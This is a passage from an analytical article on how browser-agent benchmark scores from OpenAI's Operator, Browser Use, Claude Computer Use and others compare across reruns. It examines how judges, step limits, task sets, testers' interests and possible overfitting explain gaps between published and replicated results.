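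| Operator | Computer-Using Agent | The benchmark's question only | Closed, according to Steel | 200 | Not stated |

Open-source agents don't always have better-documented tests than closed ones. Operator is the only closed product in the table, yet OpenAI gave the most complete description of its settings, including the step limit and the sampling temperature (how random the model's output is). Browserable's code is open, but its 90.4% appears in one sentence of the project description, with no details of the test. Steel identified the models from a separate report by the developers.

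A reader can partly fill some of the gaps. Zunic links to Browser Use's evaluation code, which may contain the exact prompts and the step limit. A reader can also count the agent's steps in Skyvern's published runs. But several models released in May, August and November 2024 were called "GPT-4o", and Steel couldn't establish which one Browser Use or Skyvern used.

### Scoring the product or the model

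Steel tells readers to treat each row as the result of a full system. This makes sense for someone buying a finished product, because a customer who wants invoices downloaded doesn't care whether the model or the validator noticed a mistake. Designing a good harness also takes work, and a test that required every company to use the same harness wouldn't reflect it. Such a test might also have to leave out agents like the original Operator, which needs a visible address bar.

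However, many users don't get the system that earned the score. Browserable users have to supply a key for any one of Gemini, OpenAI or Claude, according to its installation guide, and sign up with a separate provider of remote browsers. Steel lists Browserable at 90.4% with Gemini as its main model, so someone who chooses Claude is running a different agent. OpenAI later moved Operator to another model, o3, according to Steel. A system score is useful to a buyer only if the company still sells that system and says what it costs to run.

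A score can reveal something about the model even when the harness isn't fixed. GPT-4o's 54.6% on WebArena shows that a system built on the model can reach at least that level, if the model had no further training. We can infer less from a low score, such as Claude's 56% on WebVoyager, because the model might have done better with a different harness.

Using the same harness for every model doesn't completely isolate the model's effect either, since any harness favors some models over others. The order of the models can also reverse with the choice of tasks. In HAL's Browser-Use runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% on Online-Mind2Web and o3 scored 29.0%, but on AssistantBench Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.7% and o3 scored 38.8%.

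A leaderboard can serve both kinds of reader by keeping separate lists. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers desktop tasks, has a separate list for models that run without extra help. Its columns show the step limit, the number of runs, and whether the agent received an accessibility tree, wrote code or made several attempts. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% on that list in one run of up to 100 steps per task. The top score on the full board, which also includes more elaborate systems, is 90.2%. Steel also labels its WebVoyager entries as models, harnesses or systems, but ranks them all in one list.

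Developers who already have a harness need to test candidate models inside it. GPT-5 ranked first in SeeAct, but in Browser-Use it scored 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 36.3% for about a third of the listed cost.

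## What happens when someone else runs the test?

Several teams have rerun the early browser agents, and most got lower scores than those first published. The table shows how Operator, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5 scored in these tests. Mersault, which appears in one row, is a testing lab that TinyFish paid to compare its agent with three competitors.

| Agent | Tester | Published | Tasks | Judge | Score |
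|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI | January 2025 | 608 from WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 87% |
| Operator | Xue and colleagues | April 2025 | 300 from Online-Mind2Web | People | 61.3% |
| Operator | Akkil and colleagues | March 2026 | 535, revised from WebVoyager | People | 68.6% |
| Browser Use | Browser Use | December 2024 | 586 from WebVoyager | Language model, partly corrected by people | 89.1% |
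| Browser Use | Xue and colleagues | April 2025 | 300 from Online-Mind2Web | People | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | Notte | 2025 | 30 from WebVoyager | Language model | 60.2% |
| Browser Use | Mersault, for TinyFish | May 2026 | 641 from WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 88.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Kura | November 2024 | 50 from WebVoyager | None given by Steel | 56% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Xue and colleagues | April 2025 | 300 from Online-Mind2Web | People | 29.0% |

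Later testers all changed the tasks, and most also changed the judge, the step limit or the model, so none of them repeated the original test. A lower score on harder tasks doesn't show that the first score was false, so readers need to work out how much of each gap comes from these changes before using it to judge the maker's claim.

### The Online-Mind2Web study

Xue and colleagues wanted to measure how well agents navigate a website, so they started each agent on the right site and told it not to use Google Search. The human judges saw the task, the list of actions and the screenshots.

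| Agent | Success rate | Model | Step limit | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | OpenAI's own | None given | OpenAI's remote browser |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode | 50 | Chrome on the testers' computer |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | GPT-4o | 25 | Controlled by a program |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | GPT-4o | 25 | Controlled by a program |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None given | Chrome on the testers' computer |
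| Agent-E | 28.0% | GPT-4o | 25 | Controlled by a program |

The two best agents were allowed more steps than the three that ran on GPT-4o. Xue and colleagues capped the steps to save money, but they could reach Operator only through its web page, where one run took 44 minutes. In its successful runs, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, while the other agents took about as many as a person. Operator may therefore lead Browser Use partly because it could keep trying after Browser Use would have reached its step limit.

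The tasks also vary a lot in difficulty. Xue and colleagues sorted them by how many steps a person needed, into 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium ones and 74 hard ones (11 or more). On average, the agents' success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

The team also built a simple search agent to find out how many tasks need real browsing. It writes one Google query, opens a result and looks for the answer on that page only. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but 22% of 100 sampled Online-Mind2Web tasks. In the Online-Mind2Web sample, it solved nearly half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

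Shortcuts like this only partly explain the high WebVoyager scores. An agent that solves every task the search agent can solve must still solve about 73% of the others to score 87% overall, and about 78% to score 89.1%. These figures are approximate because they come from a small sample and each company removed different tasks.

The search agent was also allowed to use Google, unlike the six agents in the main test. An agent tested on WebVoyager and then in this study therefore faced harder tasks and could no longer use Google as a shortcut. The study's results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

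### How much the judge can explain

Xue and colleagues also had WebVoyager's judge, running on GPT-4o, assess the same runs. They published how often it agreed with people, but not the success rates it gave. The agreement rates are enough to work out an upper limit. If every disagreement was a failed run that the judge passed, then:

highest possible score from the judge = human score + share of disagreements

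| Agent | Human score | Disagreements | Highest possible score from WebVoyager's judge | First published WebVoyager score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 23.3% | 84.6% | 87% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% | 56% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.7% | 89.1% |

The judge's real scores were probably lower than these limits, because it must also have rejected some successful runs. Still, a lenient judge could in principle account for nearly all of the gap between the two scores for Operator and Claude, even if the tasks were equally hard.

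For Browser Use, the judge can account for at most 29 of the 59 points. The one-sided review described earlier doesn't change this limit if the reviewers make no mistakes, because it then recovers missed successes without adding false positives. Unless Browser Use's modified judge was much more generous than the original, at least 30 points must come from the tasks, the ban on Google, the step limit or some other part of the set-up.

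### Operator on harder and revised tasks

Operator's 61.3% success rate on Online-Mind2Web is fairly consistent with the 87% OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. Human judges found that Operator completed 83.1% of the easy Online-Mind2Web tasks, and OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple when it launched the agent. The difference in difficulty could explain most of the 26-point gap, although the change of judge could also explain much of it.

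Scores also depend on how strictly the judge treats filters. Xue and colleagues attribute 57.7% of Operator's failures to missing or wrong filters and sorting, as in the search for Mercedes cars that included three extra model years. If that share applies to all its failures, these mistakes lowered Operator's score by about 22 points. A more lenient judge might have passed some of these runs.

Akkil and colleagues stayed closer to the original benchmark. They kept WebVoyager's 15 categories but replaced many easy tasks with harder ones. Their version has 35 tasks for each website and 45 for search engines. Every task names the site the agent has to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. The dates in tasks update automatically, so one task's hotel stay in Bali always starts 20 days after the test. Two reviewers judged each run against written criteria.

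Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks. It solved all the tasks on Apple's website but only about 35% of those on Booking.com. Raising its Booking.com score to 87% would add only about 3.4 points to its overall score, so that site alone doesn't explain the low total. Its runs took between 29 seconds and 23 minutes.

The harder tasks probably don't explain the whole gap either. By the earlier estimate, Operator would have scored about 85% on WebVoyager without the easiest tasks. Akkil and colleagues describe about 10% of their revised tasks as needing deeper reasoning, several stages of navigation or fast-changing information. Even if Operator had failed all of these and solved 85% of the others, it would have scored about 76%. The remaining gap of seven or eight points would then come from the stricter website rule, the human judges and changes in the websites or in Operator.

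Other rules in the test should have helped Operator. A person could step in when an essential website showed a CAPTCHA, and the testers could repeat a run after an outage or a block. Blocked runs therefore probably don't explain the lower score, provided the testers recognized them all.

Akkil and colleagues reworded many WebVoyager tasks, which may have raised or lowered Operator's score. In tests reported on OpenAI's launch page, Operator found a suitable concert hall on the booking site Tagvenue in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and suggested using the filters, but in only three of ten without those hints. No one has measured how Operator responded to the new WebVoyager wording.

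The date of the test is uncertain too. The paper came out in March 2026, but the Bali booking it gives as an example starts on May 20, 2025, which under the 20-day rule means the task was generated around April 30, 2025. OpenAI later moved Operator to another model, so it isn't clear which version Akkil and colleagues tested. Running the same version on the original tasks too would have shown how much the revisions lowered the score.

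### OpenAI's model outside Operator

OpenAI also offered the model behind Operator through an API, so other companies could run it in their own harnesses. Browserbase did this for the comparison with Google's and Anthropic's models mentioned earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists Browserbase's results next to scores that Google and OpenAI had reported or that appeared on the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard.

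| Model | WebVoyager, self-reported | WebVoyager, Browserbase | Online-Mind2Web, leaderboard | Online-Mind2Web, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 88.9% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 71.4% | | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 69.4% | | 61.0% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 87.0% | 61.0% | 61.3% (Operator) | 44.3% |

Gemini's nine-point drop on WebVoyager may come entirely from the choice of tasks. For its own score, Google DeepMind updated the dates in the tasks and removed those that were still impossible, leaving 559. Browserbase published 3,772 human-verified evaluations, which is four models times the 943 tasks in the two benchmarks. It therefore seems to have kept all 643 WebVoyager tasks, including those Google removed. Google's score of 88.9% on 559 tasks is about 497 successes. If Gemini failed all the removed tasks, that would be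 77.3% of 643, slightly below what Browserbase measured.

The same correction doesn't close the gap between OpenAI's two scores. If the model had solved 87% of Google's 559 tasks and failed all the benchmark's other tasks, it would have scored 75.6%, almost 15 points more than Browserbase measured. Browserbase's test used human judges instead of GPT-4o and a limit of 75 steps instead of 200. The harness was also different, and OpenAI had warned that its model relies on a visible address bar and back button.

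The scores in the Online-Mind2Web column are easier to compare. Xue and colleagues tested Operator, and Browserbase tested the API model. Both used this benchmark and human judges, but their scores are 17 points apart, so the gap can't come from a difference in benchmark or from the switch to human judges. Browserbase allowed 50 steps, while Operator often took more than 100. The websites had also changed by October 2025, and the model in the API may not have been the same as the one in Operator. The two tests don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

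The browser could also have mattered, because some browsers get blocked more often than others. *Fara-7B* provides a rough measure of this effect. When Microsoft moved its system for generating training data to Browserbase's cloud browsers, the system's success rate on WebVoyager rose from 53% to 55%. The effect was larger on training tasks that involved flights, where the share of runs that passed Microsoft's checks rose from 3% to 11%.

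Microsoft's paper also gives WebVoyager scores of 70.9% for OpenAI's model and 73.5% for Fara-7B. The 70.9% lies between 61.0% and 87.0%, but it comes from a different set-up than either of those scores. Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager*, an index page from April 2026, repeats both of Microsoft's scores and lists a newer open-weight model, MolmoWeb-8B, at 78.2%. The two matches to the decimal suggest that someone copied Microsoft's numbers, so the page shouldn't count as another rerun.

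The 70.9% may also be partly due to a lenient judge. Wizwand lists an agent built on GPT-5 at 90.6%, the same figure that Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft got using WebVoyager's judge. Their own stricter judge passed only 71.0% of those GPT-5 runs. If WebVoyager's judge also scored OpenAI's model, human graders might have given it less than 70.9%.

### Browser Use at 30%, 60% and 88%

Browser Use has the widest spread of scores among the three agents. Task difficulty alone doesn't easily explain its 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues' averages imply that Browser Use, SeeAct, Agent-E and Claude Computer Use 3.5 solved an average of about 55% of the easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer. If Browser Use was close to that average, it did much worse on these easy tasks than it had on the whole of WebVoyager.

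The 25-step limit is one likely reason. In the company's own test, runs on Google Flights and Booking.com averaged more than 30 steps, so a limit of 25 would have stopped many of them before they finished. The limit should matter less on easy tasks. Xue and colleagues describe agents that repeated actions or stopped early when a page behaved unexpectedly. They also found several that typed everything into a search box instead of using the filters, which is likely to fail on a task with four conditions.

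The model probably explains less of the gap. Both tests used GPT-4o, although Zunic doesn't give the version. A different team, HAL, later tested the same harness with Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, and lists a score of 40.0% on its *Browser-Use* page. That is ten points above the lower GPT-4o score but less than half of 89.1%.

Notte's 60.2% is a closer check on the original claim because Notte's test used tasks from WebVoyager. No whole number of successes out of the test's 240 runs (30 tasks, eight runs each) gives 60.2%, so a few runs were probably missing from the count.

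Several parts of Notte's test put Browser Use at a disadvantage. The limit of 20 steps was even stricter than the one in the Online-Mind2Web study, and no Browser Use employees corrected the judge when it missed a success. That correction alone added 12 points in the invented example from the discussion of judges. Some of the 29-point gap here could come from the choice of just 30 tasks. Working out how much of the rest comes from the step limit, the judge and the software version would require running the same tasks under Browser Use's original settings.

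The 2026 test for TinyFish put Browser Use at 88.3%, less than a point below its original score, but this is not a successful replication. As Le explains, the agents ran on Claude Sonnet wherever the tester could choose the model, whereas the original test used GPT-4o. Browser Use also had almost 18 months to improve its harness, and Mersault had corrected 101 outdated reference answers. The result shows that Browser Use's 2026 product can reach about 88% with a GPT-4o judge, but not what the 2024 version would have scored.

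### Claude's 56% and how it spread

According to Steel, Kura ran its own agent on 602 WebVoyager tasks and Claude on a sample of 50 of them. Such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error in Claude's score. A score for Kura's agent on the same 50 tasks would have made the comparison more direct, but Steel doesn't give one.

Kura advertised the result as "31% better than Computer Use". The difference between 87% and 56% is 31 percentage points, which makes Kura's success rate about 55% higher in relative terms. The announcement also called Anthropic's software a demo, which may not be the best that Claude could do. Kura's own agent, by contrast, had a planner and a critic.

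Kura's two numbers soon reappeared more prominently in OpenAI's launch table for Operator, which lists 87.0% as the previous best WebVoyager score for other web agents, next to the 56.0% already mentioned. The table doesn't name a source, but Kura is the obvious candidate, because Browser Use had already published a higher score, 89.1%, the month before. OpenAI's own score was also 87.0%, so it only equaled the best score in the table and was lower than Browser Use's, which the table left out.

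Xue, Qi and colleagues also used the 56% as a point of comparison, explaining in a blog post about their study that they tested Claude 3.5 so that readers could set its score against that earlier WebVoyager result. Their chart describes the earlier scores as self-reported, which is wrong in Claude's case because a competitor produced the number.

On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Computer Use 3.5 scored 29.0%. The model was probably the same in both tests, because Xue and colleagues used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with which Anthropic introduced computer use. The tasks and the program that connected Claude to the browser both changed. The judge may have changed too, but Steel's notes don't say how Kura judged its runs. Most of the 27-point drop therefore can't be attributed to one cause.

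With the same judges and tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%, nearly twice its predecessor's score. Part of that gain may come from differences in step limits. Even so, within a few months Kura's result no longer described Anthropic's current product, although Steel still lists that result.

### The testers' interests

Most of these testers had something to gain from the outcome. Kura, Notte and TinyFish all sell browser agents, and each came first in the comparison it ran or paid for. The two reruns of OpenAI's model through the API accompanied the launches of competing models from Google and Microsoft, and both of those models scored higher than OpenAI's.

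Emergence AI also makes agents. Akkil and colleagues tested only Operator on their revised benchmark, so readers can't compare it with the company's own Agent-E under the same rules. University researchers can also have a stake in the results. The Ohio State group behind Online-Mind2Web had earlier built SeeAct, and one of the study's main findings was that most newer agents did no better than it. The study's acknowledgments also list gifts from Cisco, Orby AI and Amazon.

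A company's engineers know which settings suit their own agent and will notice when it breaks, but they may run a competitor's agent with the default settings and record a broken run as a failure. Companies are also less likely to publish a comparison they have lost. For both reasons, published tests would favor the companies that ran them even if no company cheated.

The scores of Notte and Browser Use show how much results can depend on who runs the test. In Notte's comparison, Notte led Browser Use 79.0% to 60.2%. In the later one, which TinyFish paid for and neither Notte nor Browser Use ran, Browser Use led 88.3% to 84.2%. The change of tester may not be the only reason for the reversal, because both products had changed in the meantime and the later test used far more tasks.

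Companies don't always win the benchmarks they publish. Skyvern's *Web Bench* introduced a benchmark of 5,750 tasks on 452 websites and ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent best overall. That ranking is more believable because Skyvern didn't put its own agent first, though the company may still benefit if its benchmark is widely used.

TinyFish's test was better controlled than most. One lab ran all four agents in the same month with the same tasks, timeouts and judge. TinyFish scored 91.1%, Browser Use 88.3%, an agent called Smooth 86.6% and Notte 84.2%. TinyFish's lead over Browser Use was about 18 tasks, but Mersault had corrected the reference answers for 101 tasks. If those corrections favored one agent even slightly, they could have changed who came first.

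Le also reports where TinyFish did badly, including on the group of sites that actively resist automation, even though the company wants to sell agents for such sites. TinyFish scored 84% on that group, while the best agent scored 91%. Its success rate was 74% on Google Flights and 67% on Cambridge Dictionary, and it had more CAPTCHA blocks and timeouts than any of the other three agents.

The post's explanation of the failures is less careful. It attributes 75% of TinyFish's failures to infrastructure (blocks, CAPTCHAs and timeouts) and concludes that the agent had understood those tasks. But a timeout doesn't show that the agent understood the task, since it may have run out of time because a page loaded slowly or because it kept clicking on the wrong menu.

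Mersault's time limit may also have affected the ranking. Timeouts caused 63% of Notte's failures, or about 64 tasks. If Notte had solved all of these with more time, it would have scored about 94%, ahead of TinyFish's 91.1%. But TinyFish would have gained from a longer limit too, so Notte might still not have overtaken it.

Outsiders can check some of these tests more fully than others. Kura offered a technical description and a video of its agent at work. Notte published its test program, which Steel links to. Le describes the method and names the version of Mersault's harness, but doesn't mention releasing the individual runs or the corrected answers. Akkil and colleagues published their revised tasks and the tool their reviewers used. They also recommend that testers release a recording of every run, though their paper doesn't mention releasing the recordings of Operator's runs.

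Browserbase sells cloud browsers and worked with Google on the Gemini launch, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison, but it went furthest in making its results checkable. It says it published the traces and verdicts for all 3,772 evaluations. Anyone who doubts the 61.0% for OpenAI's model can look through the failed runs and count how many failed because the task was impossible, the agent was blocked or the model made a mistake.

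## Have newer benchmarks made the scores comparable?

In the 2025 study by Xue and colleagues, Operator had the best score on Online-Mind2Web, at 61.3%. By August 2026, several systems had passed 97%. Their makers started from the same list of tasks, so the scores are easier to compare than those on WebVoyager. However, they used different judges, and some of the best-known scores never went through the benchmark's official human review.

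### From 61.3% to 97.7%

Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* announced a score of 97% for Browser Use's cloud agent and called it the highest ever. Browser Use (2026) dates the test to March. In April, Steel's table, *Online Mind2Web*, ranked the agent first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Agent Browser Protocol (a tool that lets a model operate a browser) and TinyFish.

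Two newer results are slightly higher. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports 97.3% for the company's own agent, and Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) lists an agent from the company Hark as the official leader with 97.7%.

| System | Score | Reported | Judge | Runs published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | October 2025 | Three people per task, checked by the benchmark's organisers | Yes, according to Müller |
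| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | November 2025 | People, through the evaluation company Halluminate | No, according to Müller |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | March 2026 | Browser Use's own judge, built on Claude | Answers and verdicts |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | By April 2026 | Not disclosed, according to Yutori | No, according to Müller |
| Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | By April 2026 | None given by Steel | Yes |
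| TinyFish | 90% | By April 2026 | Probably WebJudge | Yes |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | July 2026 | Careerflow's reviewers and the organisers | Not stated |
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | August 2026 | People, on the official leaderboard | Not stated |

The three highest scores correspond to 291, 292 and 293 solved tasks. Careerflow also says that an agent called Blink reports a perfect score after its reviewers checked the runs. Blink announced its result in February 2026 in a post titled *Online Mind2Web*, but the leaderboard on Careerflow's page doesn't include it.

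Readers can check an advertised score when the runs behind it are published. TinyFish released all 300 of its runs, with one attempt per task. TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%* reports 40 failures, which leaves 260 successes, or 86.7%, but TinyFish's *Benchmarks* (2026) advertises 89.9%. Excluding the 12 failed runs that websites blocked would give 90.3%, but TinyFish doesn't explain the gap between 86.7% and 89.9%. In another announcement, TinyFish says its judge agrees with people 85% of the time, a rate consistent with WebJudge.

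Agent Browser Protocol's exact score, 90.53%, doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 300 tasks. The largest number of tasks below 300 that could produce this score is 285, with 258 successes, so the agent's developer may have left out 15 tasks.

Browser Use's comparison overstates its lead. Müller lists Agent Browser Protocol at 86% and TinyFish at 81%, next to 97% for Browser Use. The competitors' figures match their scores on the hard tasks alone (85.5% and about 81%), while Browser Use's 97% covers easy, medium and hard tasks. Comparing overall scores reduces its lead over Agent Browser Protocol from 11 points to between six and seven.

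GPT-5.4 has at least had an outside test. Microsoft ran the model in its own harness on all 300 tasks, with the benchmark's automatic judge at its default settings, and got 86.67%, six points below OpenAI's figure. Either the harness or the judge could easily account for a gap of that size, but nobody can tell which while OpenAI's method is unknown.

### How Browser Use tuned its agent

Browser Use reached 97% with an automated process in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a command-line tool to run tests and find out why tasks failed. Each Claude Code session gets a goal and works through 20 cycles without supervision, and several sessions run in parallel. Müller tells them to try large changes, because variation between runs hides the effect of small ones. He then decides which changes to merge.

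The biggest improvement came when Claude Code let the browser agent write its own programs. The agent could already click and type, and now it could also use Python to pull data out of a page's code. The rest of the gain came from fixing hundreds of unusual cases.

Müller argues that this kind of agent needs a new judge. A judge that reads only screenshots may conclude that the agent invented data it had extracted with a program, because no screenshot shows the data. Browser Use therefore built a judge that is itself an agent. Müller writes that the company aligned it with human judges, but he doesn't give an agreement rate.

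His argument has some merit, but developers can still follow the official procedure. Microsoft instructed its agent to save screenshots at critical points and log its actions, so that the standard judge could assess the runs. Human reviewers judged Navigator n1.5, which also runs code on web pages.

The new judge also applies different standards. Browser Use's results repository, *Online Mind2Web*, contains the judge's instructions. Unlike WebJudge, Browser Use's judge grades the final answer and gives more weight to the outcome than to the steps taken to reach it, so it could pass a run that used a keyword search, even though WebJudge would fail it. The 97% and Operator's 61.3% are therefore different measurements.

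One instruction counts "not found" as a success if the agent searches thoroughly and correctly finds nothing, which matters particularly for old tasks. Browser Use stresses that it kept all 300 tasks, but under this rule an expired task can become a success, which helps the score more than removing the task would. Readers could count these cases in the published answers.

They would have more trouble checking the agent's work. The judge's instructions are to accept specific details only if the actions show that the agent reached the source. According to the repository, the result files contain the task, the answer, the verdict and some data about the run, but it mentions no screenshots or list of actions. The files seem sufficient to spot a wrong price but not to find out how the agent arrived at it.

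The company's two accounts of its nine failures also differ. Müller blames unavailable or changed websites and ambiguous prompts. In the repository, the company classes seven as genuine failures, including a search for an Airbnb in Cleveland. It describes the other two, making a meme with a frog and solving a chess puzzle, as impossible for any browser agent. If Blink's perfect score is right, neither task is impossible. Browser Use still counted both as failures in its headline score.

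### Is the 97% a product of overfitting?

An agent tuned on a fixed set of tasks can overfit, meaning it gets better at those tasks without getting better at anything else. Müller acknowledges that his loop tends to overfit. He says that he rejects changes that help with only one task, that the loop sees only the training part of the data, and that the agent also improved on older datasets it had never seen.

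Those are sensible precautions, but Müller doesn't say how many of the 300 tasks, if any, were in the training part, or how the agent scored on the rest. The published information is therefore consistent with different scores on unseen tasks. If the loop trained on 240 of the tasks and the agent solved all of them, the nine failures would be among the other 60, and the score on unseen tasks would be 85%. If the loop trained on none of the 300, that score would be 97%.

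Separating the tasks also doesn't prevent overfitting to the judge. Müller called Browser Use's new judge key to making the loop work. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the loop will favor agents that give such answers, and the same judge will accept them again on unseen tasks. Browser Use has also described building a judge into the agent's code to check its work during normal use. It isn't clear whether the agent used such a check in the 97% test.

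Human verdicts on the held-out tasks would answer both objections. Browser Use could also submit its runs for official review. The only score for Browser Use on Yutori's July 2026 list is still the 30.0% from the 2025 study.

### Yutori's paired scores

When Yutori launched its first Navigator agent, it published two scores for each of five systems, one from human judges and one from WebJudge (*Introducing Navigator*, 2025). The scores for Anthropic's models suggest that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with human judges (61.0% to 55.0%) but lower with WebJudge (47.7% to 59.3%).

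The human scores and the WebJudge scores come from different runs. Yutori took the human scores from Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and Google DeepMind attributes them to Browserbase's test. The WebJudge scores come from Yutori's own runs. Steel's table lists the 55.0% as a result under "identical evaluation settings", but Yutori makes that claim only about the WebJudge scores.

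Yutori's other tests suggest that the set-up caused the reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Yutori's own benchmark of live websites, by 74.2% to 57.7%, and on a set of simulated sites, by 67.7% to 52.3%. When human raters compared Navigator with each model on the same browser infrastructure, Navigator's answers won 61.6% of the comparisons against Claude Sonnet 4 but only 53.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yutori concludes that earlier tests probably underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5.

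A sounder example is on the same page. For Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Operator, Yutori took both scores from the official leaderboard.

| System | Human judges | WebJudge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 points |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 3.0 points |

Gemini leads Operator by 7.7 points when people judge the results, but Operator leads by one point when WebJudge does. One point is only three tasks, so it is safer to say that WebJudge removes Gemini's lead than that it proves Operator better. Different people also judged the two agents. Google DeepMind collected the human verdicts on Gemini and asked its judges to consider the final answer, which WebJudge doesn't read.

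The table also suggests that WebJudge has become too strict for newer agents. OSU NLP Group reports an average gap of 3.8 points between WebJudge and human scores for the agents of early 2025. The gap is three to four times as large for the two newer systems. An agent scored by WebJudge can therefore look much weaker than an equally good agent scored by people.

A more controlled experiment shows that the choice of judge affects the score. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic describes how Browser Use had 11 language-model judges assess the same 104 finished runs. The strictest judge passed 62.5% of the runs and the most lenient passed 83.7%. The judges unanimously passed 48 runs and failed nine, but disagreed about the other 47.

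In one of the disputed runs, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website and report how many followers a top contributor had. The recommendations page required a login, so the agent picked another space and correctly reported 227 followers for someone there. Five judges passed the run and six failed it. They had the same evidence but disagreed about whether a different space was acceptable, which the task instructions don't cover.

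### The official rules

OSU NLP Group, which organises Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation to avoid mixing scores from different judges. Besides the rules about the starting website and the agent's own statements, the group asks entrants to run WebJudge on o4-mini and not to train their agents on the tasks. It has also published its human verdicts for each task, so a developer who can run only part of the benchmark can compare results on the same subset.

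To follow the benchmark's rules, Google DeepMind switched off two of Gemini's standard actions, searching the web and going directly to another web address, and deleted the sentences about them from the agent's instructions. The 69.0% score is therefore for a slightly more restricted agent than the one Google's customers received.

According to Careerflow, a submission now needs both a WebJudge score and the paid human review. Entrants receive a verdict for each task with the evidence behind it. The review can raise a score as well as lower it. Yutori scored Navigator n1.5 at 94.5% in its internal evaluation, and the outside reviewers raised this to 97.3%.

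The human-evaluated leaderboard is probably the best place to compare systems on this benchmark, but few current systems are on it. In Yutori's July chart, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.1% with an automatic judge that Browserbase built, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 90.2% in Yutori's own test under the official guidelines. Neither is an official result. HAL's table, also called *Online Mind2Web*, is currently closed to new models, so it can't provide the missing comparisons.

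Careerflow charges $10 for each run it reviews after the first full set. In principle, a company could rerun only the tasks it failed and pay to have those runs reviewed, which would amount to a second attempt. Careerflow doesn't say on its page whether a company may combine old and new runs into one score.

Careerflow's table also contains a probable mistake. It lists an agent called ACT-2, running on GPT-5.4, with 57.3% overall and 81.9%, 54.5% and 35.1% on the three difficulty levels. Steel gives the same four numbers for ACT-1, an older agent by the same company from August 2025. Somebody most likely copied the old scores into the new row.

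### New benchmarks from agent makers

Several systems score above 97% on Online-Mind2Web, so it can no longer separate the best agents well. Companies and universities have built harder or broader benchmarks, each designed to address a different weakness of the old ones.

| | Web Bench | Browser Use Bench v2.1 | ClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Skyvern and Halluminate | Browser Use | University groups and a company |
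| Size | 5,750 tasks on 452 sites | 180 tasks on live sites | 153 tasks on 144 sites |
| Type of task | Reading and changing data | Long tasks without irreversible actions | Orders, bookings, applications |
| Judge | People | GPT-5.6 Luna with a scoring guide | Page checks and a language model |
| Best result | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-6.1 Sol, 81.3 points | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.3% |

Skyvern created Web Bench to cover more websites and more kinds of task than WebVoyager does. Its sites are a sample of the 1,000 most visited in the world, excluding duplicates, paywalled sites and sites without an English version. It separates "read" tasks, such as finding a price, from "write" tasks, such as logging in, filling out a form or downloading a file. Every agent had at most 50 steps, and people checked the results.

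Anthropic's agent came first overall and on read tasks, but Skyvern's own agent came first on write tasks. All the agents did much worse on write tasks, so the overall ranking depends heavily on how many write tasks a company includes.

Skyvern used its own browser infrastructure to run the models that come without a browser. That removes one difference between them, but it doesn't show how they would do on other infrastructure. Skyvern also tried its agent on Browserbase and reports that its own browsers got into more websites. That may be true, but Skyvern has a commercial interest in the result because it sells its browser infrastructure.

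The human checks on Web Bench cost about $3,000 per agent. Even if people judged only the 2,454 public tasks, that is about $1.20 per run, roughly a tenth of what Careerflow charges for Online-Mind2Web. Web Bench's reviewers probably spent less time on each run, so the human judging may be quite different on the two benchmarks.

Browser Use started with tasks its customers had submitted. Yue explains in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* that the company reduced several hundred million of them to about ten million distinct ones, took a sample and replaced personal data with an invented persona. It removed tasks that were too easy, impossible or likely to expire. Nine models then attempted each remaining task twice. For each task, an agent built on Claude Fable 5 read all 18 attempts, checked facts on the live website and wrote a rubric, a list of requirements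 with points for each.

A language model judge checks which of the rubric's requirements a run has met, and a program adds up the points. If the judge finds that the agent invented something, the run gets zero. The rubric should make verdicts more consistent, because the judge no longer has to decide for itself whether, say, a substitute page is acceptable.

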